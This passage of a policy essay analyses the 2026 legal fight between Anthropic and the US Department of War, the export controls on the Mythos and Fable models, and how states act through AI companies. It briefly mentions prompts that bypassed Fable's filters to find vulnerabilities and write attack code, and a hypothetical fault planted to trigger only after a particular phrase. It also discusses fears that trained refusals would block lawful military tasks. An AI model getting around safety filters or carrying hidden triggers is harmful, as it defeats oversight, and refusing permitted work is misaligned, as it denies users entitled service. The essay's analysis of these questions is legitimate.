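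| Training | Shapes what the model will and won't do | Also shapes the model, though the evidence does not list every refusal |

The two prohibitions that caused the dispute therefore existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. Lethal autonomous warfare here means that the model itself picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon.

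The limits that training places on a model are harder to identify than those in a contract. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in the same dispute, Anthropic has disabled specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a written constitution of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. A model trained this way may refuse a request that no contract clause forbids. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

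The department wanted an "any lawful use" term, which lets a government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits set by the supplier. Even under that term, the model could still refuse a lawful order, because changing the contract does not remove its trained refusals.

### Why a new version matters

A model is a large file of numbers. Once the department or its contractor has installed a copy, that copy runs without Anthropic's help, and Judge Lin found that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change anything in a model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it, because it cannot patch the file like ordinary software.

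The supplier regains its influence when the department replaces a model. New training may cause the new model to refuse tasks that its predecessor performed, or to perform them worse, even if nobody at the company intended this. The department can keep the old version, but then it falls behind armed forces with newer models. The appeals court's majority made this point against Anthropic, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

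Judge Lin thought that testing largely addressed the concern. The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before deployment, using prompts that mimic real work, and the department decides when to install it.

The rarer a fault is, the more tests it takes to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new version of a model wrongly refuses one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. If the department tries 500 such requests, the chance of seeing no refusals is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. With 3,000 requests, the chance falls to 5 percent. If troops then make 10,000 such requests in the field, they should expect about ten refusals. Both tests would probably miss a fault that someone had planted to appear only after a particular phrase.

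The majority's worry about new versions is valid, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both prohibitions in force.

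That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predates what AI makes possible. For example, a model could piece together scattered records that an agency may lawfully hold about millions of people, a task too large for any human staff.

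On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. By then its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had two further complaints about Anthropic. He said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record identify the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the dispute over the executive's questions was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

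There is no evidence that Anthropic stopped or tried to stop any military operation. A commander would still have good reason to dislike having to call the company in the middle of one.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

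Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others. Just over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and barred every military contractor from doing any business with it. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

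The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. Justice Department lawyers later told the California court that one of the designations would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Amodei (2026) told customers much the same on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. By then the post had alarmed corporate customers, more than a hundred of whom contacted Anthropic.

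### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that they rest on separate authorities. Differences in the laws' wording turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last verb in the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
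| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The interim orders went the same way as the final rulings. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation; The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in how the department buys AI during an active military conflict.

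### What "manipulate" means

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. The Washington case depended on whether someone can manipulate a product openly and with good intentions.

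Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that they can. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes how he used the verbs' dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" means to decline to allow. Neither definition includes a motive. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that have stopped tasks government users requested, and the argument over an overseas operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions are noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also thought judges should defer to the department on national security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its fear of "overly constrained AI models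 shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking important operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the legislative history also showed that the law was aimed at nefarious actors who tamper with equipment, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She objected that the majority's reading turns a supplier from a possible manipulator into a certain one as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a term that the department thinks unreasonable. Anthropic's replacement would then face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing in May, she had called the designation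 "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The text partly supports the majority's broad reading. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". But that reading makes much of the list redundant. If manipulation covers every skilful arrangement that stops a product from doing something, it already covers most sabotage, and it might also cover a software licence that expires on schedule.

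*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that honest licence terms now look like security risks. The statute does limit the Secretary, who must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This limit is weak if courts defer to him on both findings.

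### Refusal or retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for criticising it, but does not require the government to buy from a critic. Both courts therefore had to decide why the department had acted, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for them. On motive, she relied mainly on the government's own statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric, and Michael had complained in a memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same usage restrictions had been in force for two years without any recorded security concern. In March, Michael warned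 that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but he dropped this claim in his next declaration a week later and discussed only new versions. The government also said it would fear secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, so by its own account accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the measures.

The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the measures came only after it rejected the term. If speech had been the problem, the department would hardly have kept negotiating after the public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the company's advocacy is protected, but agreed with the government that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered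 essential. Thayer (2026), who had supported the government as a friend of the court in the Washington case, argues on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

The timing does not settle the matter, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the refusal and the criticism. Michael's memo partly supports each side. Of the four reasons he gave for the rising risk, only the conduct in the press is plainly about public speech. The others were the restrictive terms, the supposed approval role and the questions about an operation.

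The breadth of the punishment is better evidence of retaliation. A refusal to permit autonomous weapons may explain why a war department would drop a supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to do the same, or why contractors were banned from private dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that ban. Retaliation is the better explanation of these broad orders, which only Lin reviewed. The narrower exclusion that the Washington court reviewed could have followed from the contract dispute alone.

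The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply beforehand, and that Hegseth had asserted without analysis that no milder measure would be enough. The Washington majority thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough. The department sent its supporting material on 19 March and rejected Anthropic's reply on 3 June. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

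On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to grant the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse noted that the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

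For now, Lin's ruling removes the government-wide ban, the boycott by contractors and the designation under section 3252. The exclusion under section 4713 stands, so Anthropic remains barred from the department's own supply chain.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. OpenAI signed a contract with the department on the evening of the blacklisting, according to *AI 158 The Department of War*.

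OpenAI then published parts of its agreement. The department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. These limits resemble Anthropic's two prohibitions, but the department could loosen the one on weapons by changing its own policy on human control.

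OpenAI also said that it would supply the models only through the cloud and would run its own safety filters there. Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more technical control over its models in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which ran without any connection to Anthropic. The department punished Anthropic partly because it feared a supplier's control, yet on the same day it accepted a supplier that kept more control. The department seems to have been less worried about this kind of control than about an explicit prohibition.

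Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February 2026. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, so Google would have little to enforce. Neither company has published its full contract, so the exact terms are uncertain. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

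### The Nimbus contract

Israel appears to have limited suppliers' ability to enforce conditions earlier and more thoroughly. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing leaked documents and people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the contract bars the companies from suspending or withdrawing Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their standard terms of service. The full contract is not public.

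Usage terms normally limit what a customer may do and let the supplier stop the service if the customer breaks those limits. An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's own limits, since the customer may do whatever the law permits. The Nimbus contract reportedly keeps the companies' general rules but prevents them from enforcing those rules by stopping the service. The Nimbus approach may be safer for the customer, because the service continues even if the two sides disagree about whether a use is lawful.

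Microsoft was not bound by such a clause when it disabled services for Unit 8200. Israel could demand one from Google and Amazon because it was still choosing between bidders, and a government has the most bargaining power before it moves its data. Google and Amazon could presumably still breach the contract and cut off the service, but they would face a lawsuit and probably lose the customer.

### How far a condition binds a state

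Anthropic's two prohibitions stayed in place for about two years while they had little practical effect on the department. There is no public evidence that the department wanted to use Claude for either forbidden purpose in that time, and no known operation went differently because of the prohibitions. They became a source of conflict once the department wanted a general right to decide for itself how to use the model.

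The department could then turn to OpenAI, which signed within hours, but OpenAI was an imperfect substitute. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the model had "exquisite capabilities". In April, although the department had rejected Anthropic's conditions, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model, according to news reports in the court record.

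Punishment changes the bargain more than replacement does. A supplier that refuses to drop a condition expects to lose roughly

*R* + *q* × *P*,

where *R* is the revenue from the contract, *P* is the cost of any further punishment, and *q* is the chance that the punishment takes effect and survives in court. The supplier should keep the condition only if it values it more than that sum.

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If *P* is $2 billion, a low reading of that phrase, the expected cost of refusing depends almost entirely on *q*.

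| Chance that the punishment holds (*q*) | Expected cost of refusing, first year |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 0.5 | $1.1 billion |
| 1 | $2.1 billion |

The estimate of *P* comes from Anthropic, and most of the estimated loss probably came from the broad orders that Lin has struck down. The government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin's injunction was protecting it. The surviving exclusion would cost less. Even so, few suppliers could absorb a loss close to this size over two clauses, and a smaller company would probably have signed.

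The punishment also affects companies that have done nothing. Lin observed that a public example works by deterring others, and trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. A supplier that has watched this case may never propose a condition, and its restraint would be as hard to detect as a threat that succeeds in private.

Training a model to refuse certain uses is a more reliable limit than a contract clause, because the refusals work even if the contract permits every use and the supplier can't see how the model is used. But the state can test for refusals and reject a version that refuses too much. It can also retrain an open-weight model to refuse less. Under the Washington ruling, a supplier that builds such limits into a model counts as a risk for doing so.

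Currently, a supplier's condition binds the American military only while the military finds it easier to comply than to replace or punish the supplier. A foreign government that cannot blacklist an American company can only replace it, so the same two clauses could be firm limits for a small state with no good substitute. If the full court in Washington adopts Henderson's reading, *q* would fall close to zero for limits that a supplier states openly, and the supplier's expected loss from keeping them would fall back towards the value of the lost contract.

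## When a government acts through its companies

The legal authority that let the US government punish Anthropic also lets it use American companies against people abroad. The government can order a company to hand over a foreigner's data or to stop serving that person. When it does, the company's home state is exercising influence that looks private.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how governments use companies to coerce others. Money, information and goods cross borders through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Companies built these hubs mostly to save costs, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for coercion in two ways. It can make the owner hand over information about the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison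 design that lets one guard watch every cell. It can also make the owner shut somebody out, which is called the chokepoint effect.

To act through a company that runs a network hub, a state needs legal authority over the hub as well as laws and agencies that can give the company orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could both monitor others through financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, and cut them off from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor others without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

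That last finding is out of date for AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Export control law already existed in 2019, but applying it to a particular model that people use over the internet was new.

Farrell and Newman argued against liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to develop several hubs and dependence to become more mutual over time. AI computing has so far become more concentrated instead, as the five largest American owners' share of the world's compute rose between 2024 and the end of 2025.

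The leverage rule shows what a home state gains from this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ministry's cloud service is worth 100 points, the best American alternative 90, and the best non-American alternative 50. The current American supplier has leverage of only 10, because the ministry can switch to its American rival. If Washington can give orders to both suppliers, it has leverage of 50, because the ministry's only alternative is then the non-American one. Competition among American companies therefore doesn't protect the ministry from the American government.

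### Six tools

Sanctions forbid dealings with a named person or organisation. Export controls restrict a product or technology, but a government can choose individual customers by granting licences to supply them. The Trump administration scrapped an earlier scheme for controlling chip exports in May 2025 and later cleared Nvidia's powerful H200 chip for a limited number of Chinese firms, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by the Grenada Chronicle.

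A government can use procurement to put financial pressure on companies, favouring suppliers that accept its terms and excluding the others, as with the supply chain designation of Anthropic. Compulsory powers let it order a company to supply something, such as data. The US government threatened to use one such power, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic.

Data collection produced the best-known case of the panopticon effect. In 2013 the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency (NSA) gathered international email traffic. One of the agency's slides showed the logos of several American internet companies. Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary at the time, recalls the episode in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. The first report wrongly claimed that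 the agency was tapping directly into the companies' central servers, and the companies later published figures showing a modest number of requests. The distrust lasted anyway, and the European Union's highest court has since struck down two successive arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

The last tool is an informal request, which needs no statute and leaves no order for a court to review. A company may agree because it shares the government's concern, or because it expects the government to use one of the other tools if it refuses.

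### The prosecutor's email account

In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged war crimes in Gaza. President Trump responded with sanctions, as heise online's *Criminal Court* describes. His order of 6 February 2025 targeted the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and sanctions on four judges followed, according to *Life under sanctions*. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the people named.

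Khan then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled the account (Quell, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, May 2025). Khan also lost the use of his bank accounts in Britain, his home country, which shows that American sanctions reach beyond the United States. Farrell and Newman describe the same pattern in the 2018 sanctions on Iran, many of which applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in America. Such firms tend to comply because they depend on access to the American financial system.

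Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft added that it had been in touch with the court from February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Microsoft therefore accepts that Khan lost its services, but it did not say in the statement who disconnected him.

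A Microsoft director, Hugh Milward, later told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". The company then asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It remains unclear who switched the account off, but the sanctions were the cause in either case. Microsoft may have told the court it could no longer serve Khan, and the court may then have removed him to protect everyone else's service, which would fit most of these statements.

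The sanctions as a whole seem to have hurt the court badly, and heise online described its work as virtually paralysed. The loss of the email account probably contributed little to that, because Khan could replace it quickly. Losing Microsoft's services across the court would have been much worse. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The court has a strong reason to switch because it investigates allies of the United States, Microsoft's home country, even if Microsoft has behaved as well as the law allows.

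### Who got Mythos first

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software by itself. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before comparable tools became common. The NSA was among them, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could also try it.

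Early access matters for security because finding a security flaw can help either a defender or an attacker. A government with the model can look for flaws in its own networks, while a government without it depends on others to share their findings. Early access may also give an agency such as the NSA, which breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, an advantage over states that are still waiting. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used Mythos against any of those states.

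At first Anthropic chose who received access to Mythos. Later that month the White House told Anthropic it opposed adding about 70 more recipients, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional recipients with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). No report mentions a legal order at this stage.

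The government was hardly a single actor with a plan. As late as 10 June, technology leaders in federal agencies complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get or use Mythos, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (*Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026).

The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found weaknesses in systems that European banks and governments use every day. No European institution could see those findings. OpenAI, meanwhile, gave the European Commission access to its own new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports a Commission spokesman's warning that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if it needed to, once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August.

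At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access the company would get to EU systems.

### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released a new version in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger filters against use in cyberattacks, went on general sale. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a US government order to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

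The order could apply to foreigners in America because US export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

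The trigger was a report from Amazon, another supplier, whose researchers had found prompts that got around Fable's filters and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Administration officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse such models, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

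Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass exposed nothing special. It reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration. If that is right, the order denied Chinese intelligence very little on this point. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but other researchers can check the claim by running the models.

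A senior administration official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government may have used its formal power because those requests failed.

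On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. He based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and malicious activity and to work with the government on releasing current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to its most capable new models and a share of its computing power for government tests.

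The controls lasted 18 days. The commitments may matter more, because they also cover models that did not exist yet.

OpenAI complied without being ordered to. On 26 June it said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it limited the model to a small group of vetted partners whose details it shared with the authorities. OpenAI may have agreed with the officials' concerns, but it had also just seen what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Earlier in June a presidential order had set out a voluntary review process, and Kerry notes that companies had negotiated the proposed review period down from 90 days to 30.

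### What allies lost

The immediate damage abroad was probably modest. Anthropic's older models kept working, and its coding tool and chat service fell back to one of them, Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Other American companies' models also remained available. In terms of the invented example, Washington used the 10 points of leverage from blocking one supplier and did not use the other 40. No report links the shutdown to a failed military operation or a change in any government's policy on a war.

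The ban's political effect was far greater. Mathilde Velliet of the French Institute of International Relations said in a Bloomberg report, carried by The Edge Singapore, that the ban "materialises a risk that had been on everyone's mind". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that French and Dutch politicians who agree on little else called for Europe to have its own AI.

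ENISA's access to Mythos was delayed. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July the Commission confirmed the agency's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only around September, and only for defensive purposes. By then Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO, and Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the British institute had received.

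| Period in 2026 | Model | Who had access | Who was left out | Known US government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May | Mythos | About 50 organisations, including the NSA; the UK institute | EU institutions | Opposed adding about 70 companies |
| 12–26 June | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | No customers | Everyone | Export controls |
| From 26 June | Mythos 5 | Over 100 US companies and agencies | Foreign partners | Approved the release |
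| From 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of vetted partners | The public, at first | Asked for the limit |
| About September | Mythos 5 | About 200 organisations in Glasswing, including NATO and ENISA | The public | Controls lifted; Anthropic still coordinating access with it |
| About September | Mythos 5.1 | No published list | ENISA, the UK institute | None known |
| September | OpenAI's Astra, strongest cyber functions | Trusted testers | The public, at first | None known |

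It is unclear who was responsible for the delay in ENISA's access after 30 June. The controls had ended, so Anthropic was formally free to admit the agency, and the two sides had been arguing about terms since before the order. But Anthropic also said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners. Either the company or the government may have caused the delay, or the company may have acted on a guess about what the government would want.

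Suppliers still make some of these decisions themselves. OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached the company's own "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would initially limit the strongest functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### The cryptography findings

The companies' models have also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and government secrets private. In July 2026 Anthropic published two results from Mythos Preview, the first version of the model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved an attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic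 weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

Later findings were more serious, and the companies did not publish them. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and a Commerce Department testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in general use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused it.

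*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to pause this research and confine any later work to a small team working closely with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings.

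The NSA then disputed the reports of a requested pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). An agency could truthfully deny slowing AI in general even if it had asked for a halt to one line of research. The reports of the request rely on anonymous sources, so its exact terms remain uncertain.

VandeHei makes the larger claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves of it. If he is right, the June order was a rare public example of what the government normally does in private.

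Although the NSA employs some of the world's best codebreakers, private companies made these discoveries and then informed the agency. The government can ask a company to keep a discovery quiet only after learning of it. Other governments are in a worse position, because they use much of the same encryption and depend on two American companies and an American spy agency to tell them what is wrong with it.

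### How China controls its companies

China's government disciplines its technology companies more openly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, from listing on the stock market in what would have been the largest listing to date. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Ma largely withdrew from public life. Csernatoni (2025), in *Corporate Geopolitics*, interprets the crackdown as a signal that no company can rival the Communist Party's authority.

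Beijing also has broad legal powers to compel companies to help it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. A ministry in another country that uses a Chinese cloud service therefore has to assume that Beijing could obtain its data or end the service, whether or not Beijing has ever done either.

The two systems differ most in what a company can do about a government order. Anthropic published its objections to the June directive on the evening it arrived, and it had already sued the Department of War and won an injunction. No large Chinese company has fought its government in this way. American companies can therefore create difficulties and delays for their government that Chinese companies cannot.

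That difference is of limited help to foreign users. Anthropic objected to the June order but complied within hours, and no foreign customer had a say. A foreign customer may be safer running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines than using a service from either country, though it would still have to check how the model behaves and look elsewhere for updates if the developer stopped releasing them.

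### Rivals of the state or instruments of it

Csernatoni thinks a handful of technology companies and their owners now "rival nation-states in influence". Hammond-Errey cites research suggesting that sovereign states can no longer regulate and control American platforms. Farrell and Newman's work implies instead that the companies extend their home state's power and leave other states dependent on both the companies and that state.

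The open disagreements of 2026 are better evidence of which view is right than cases in which the company and its government agree, since the result would then be the same whoever decided. Anthropic refused the Department of War's contract terms and lost the department's business, though it kept its two conditions and won part of its case in court. It resisted requests to withdraw Fable, then obeyed a legal order to do so. In April it wanted to give Mythos to more organisations than the White House did. By September the list was longer than the one officials had opposed, but only after Anthropic had promised to work with the government on releases. The company could refuse a request, bargain or sue, but it did not defy an order that was in force.

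So the companies' home state can exert control over them. A small country that buys from them has far less control and can't order Anthropic to do anything. The EU is between the two. It has a large market and its own enforcement powers, yet its cybersecurity agency still waited months for a model that the NSA had in April.

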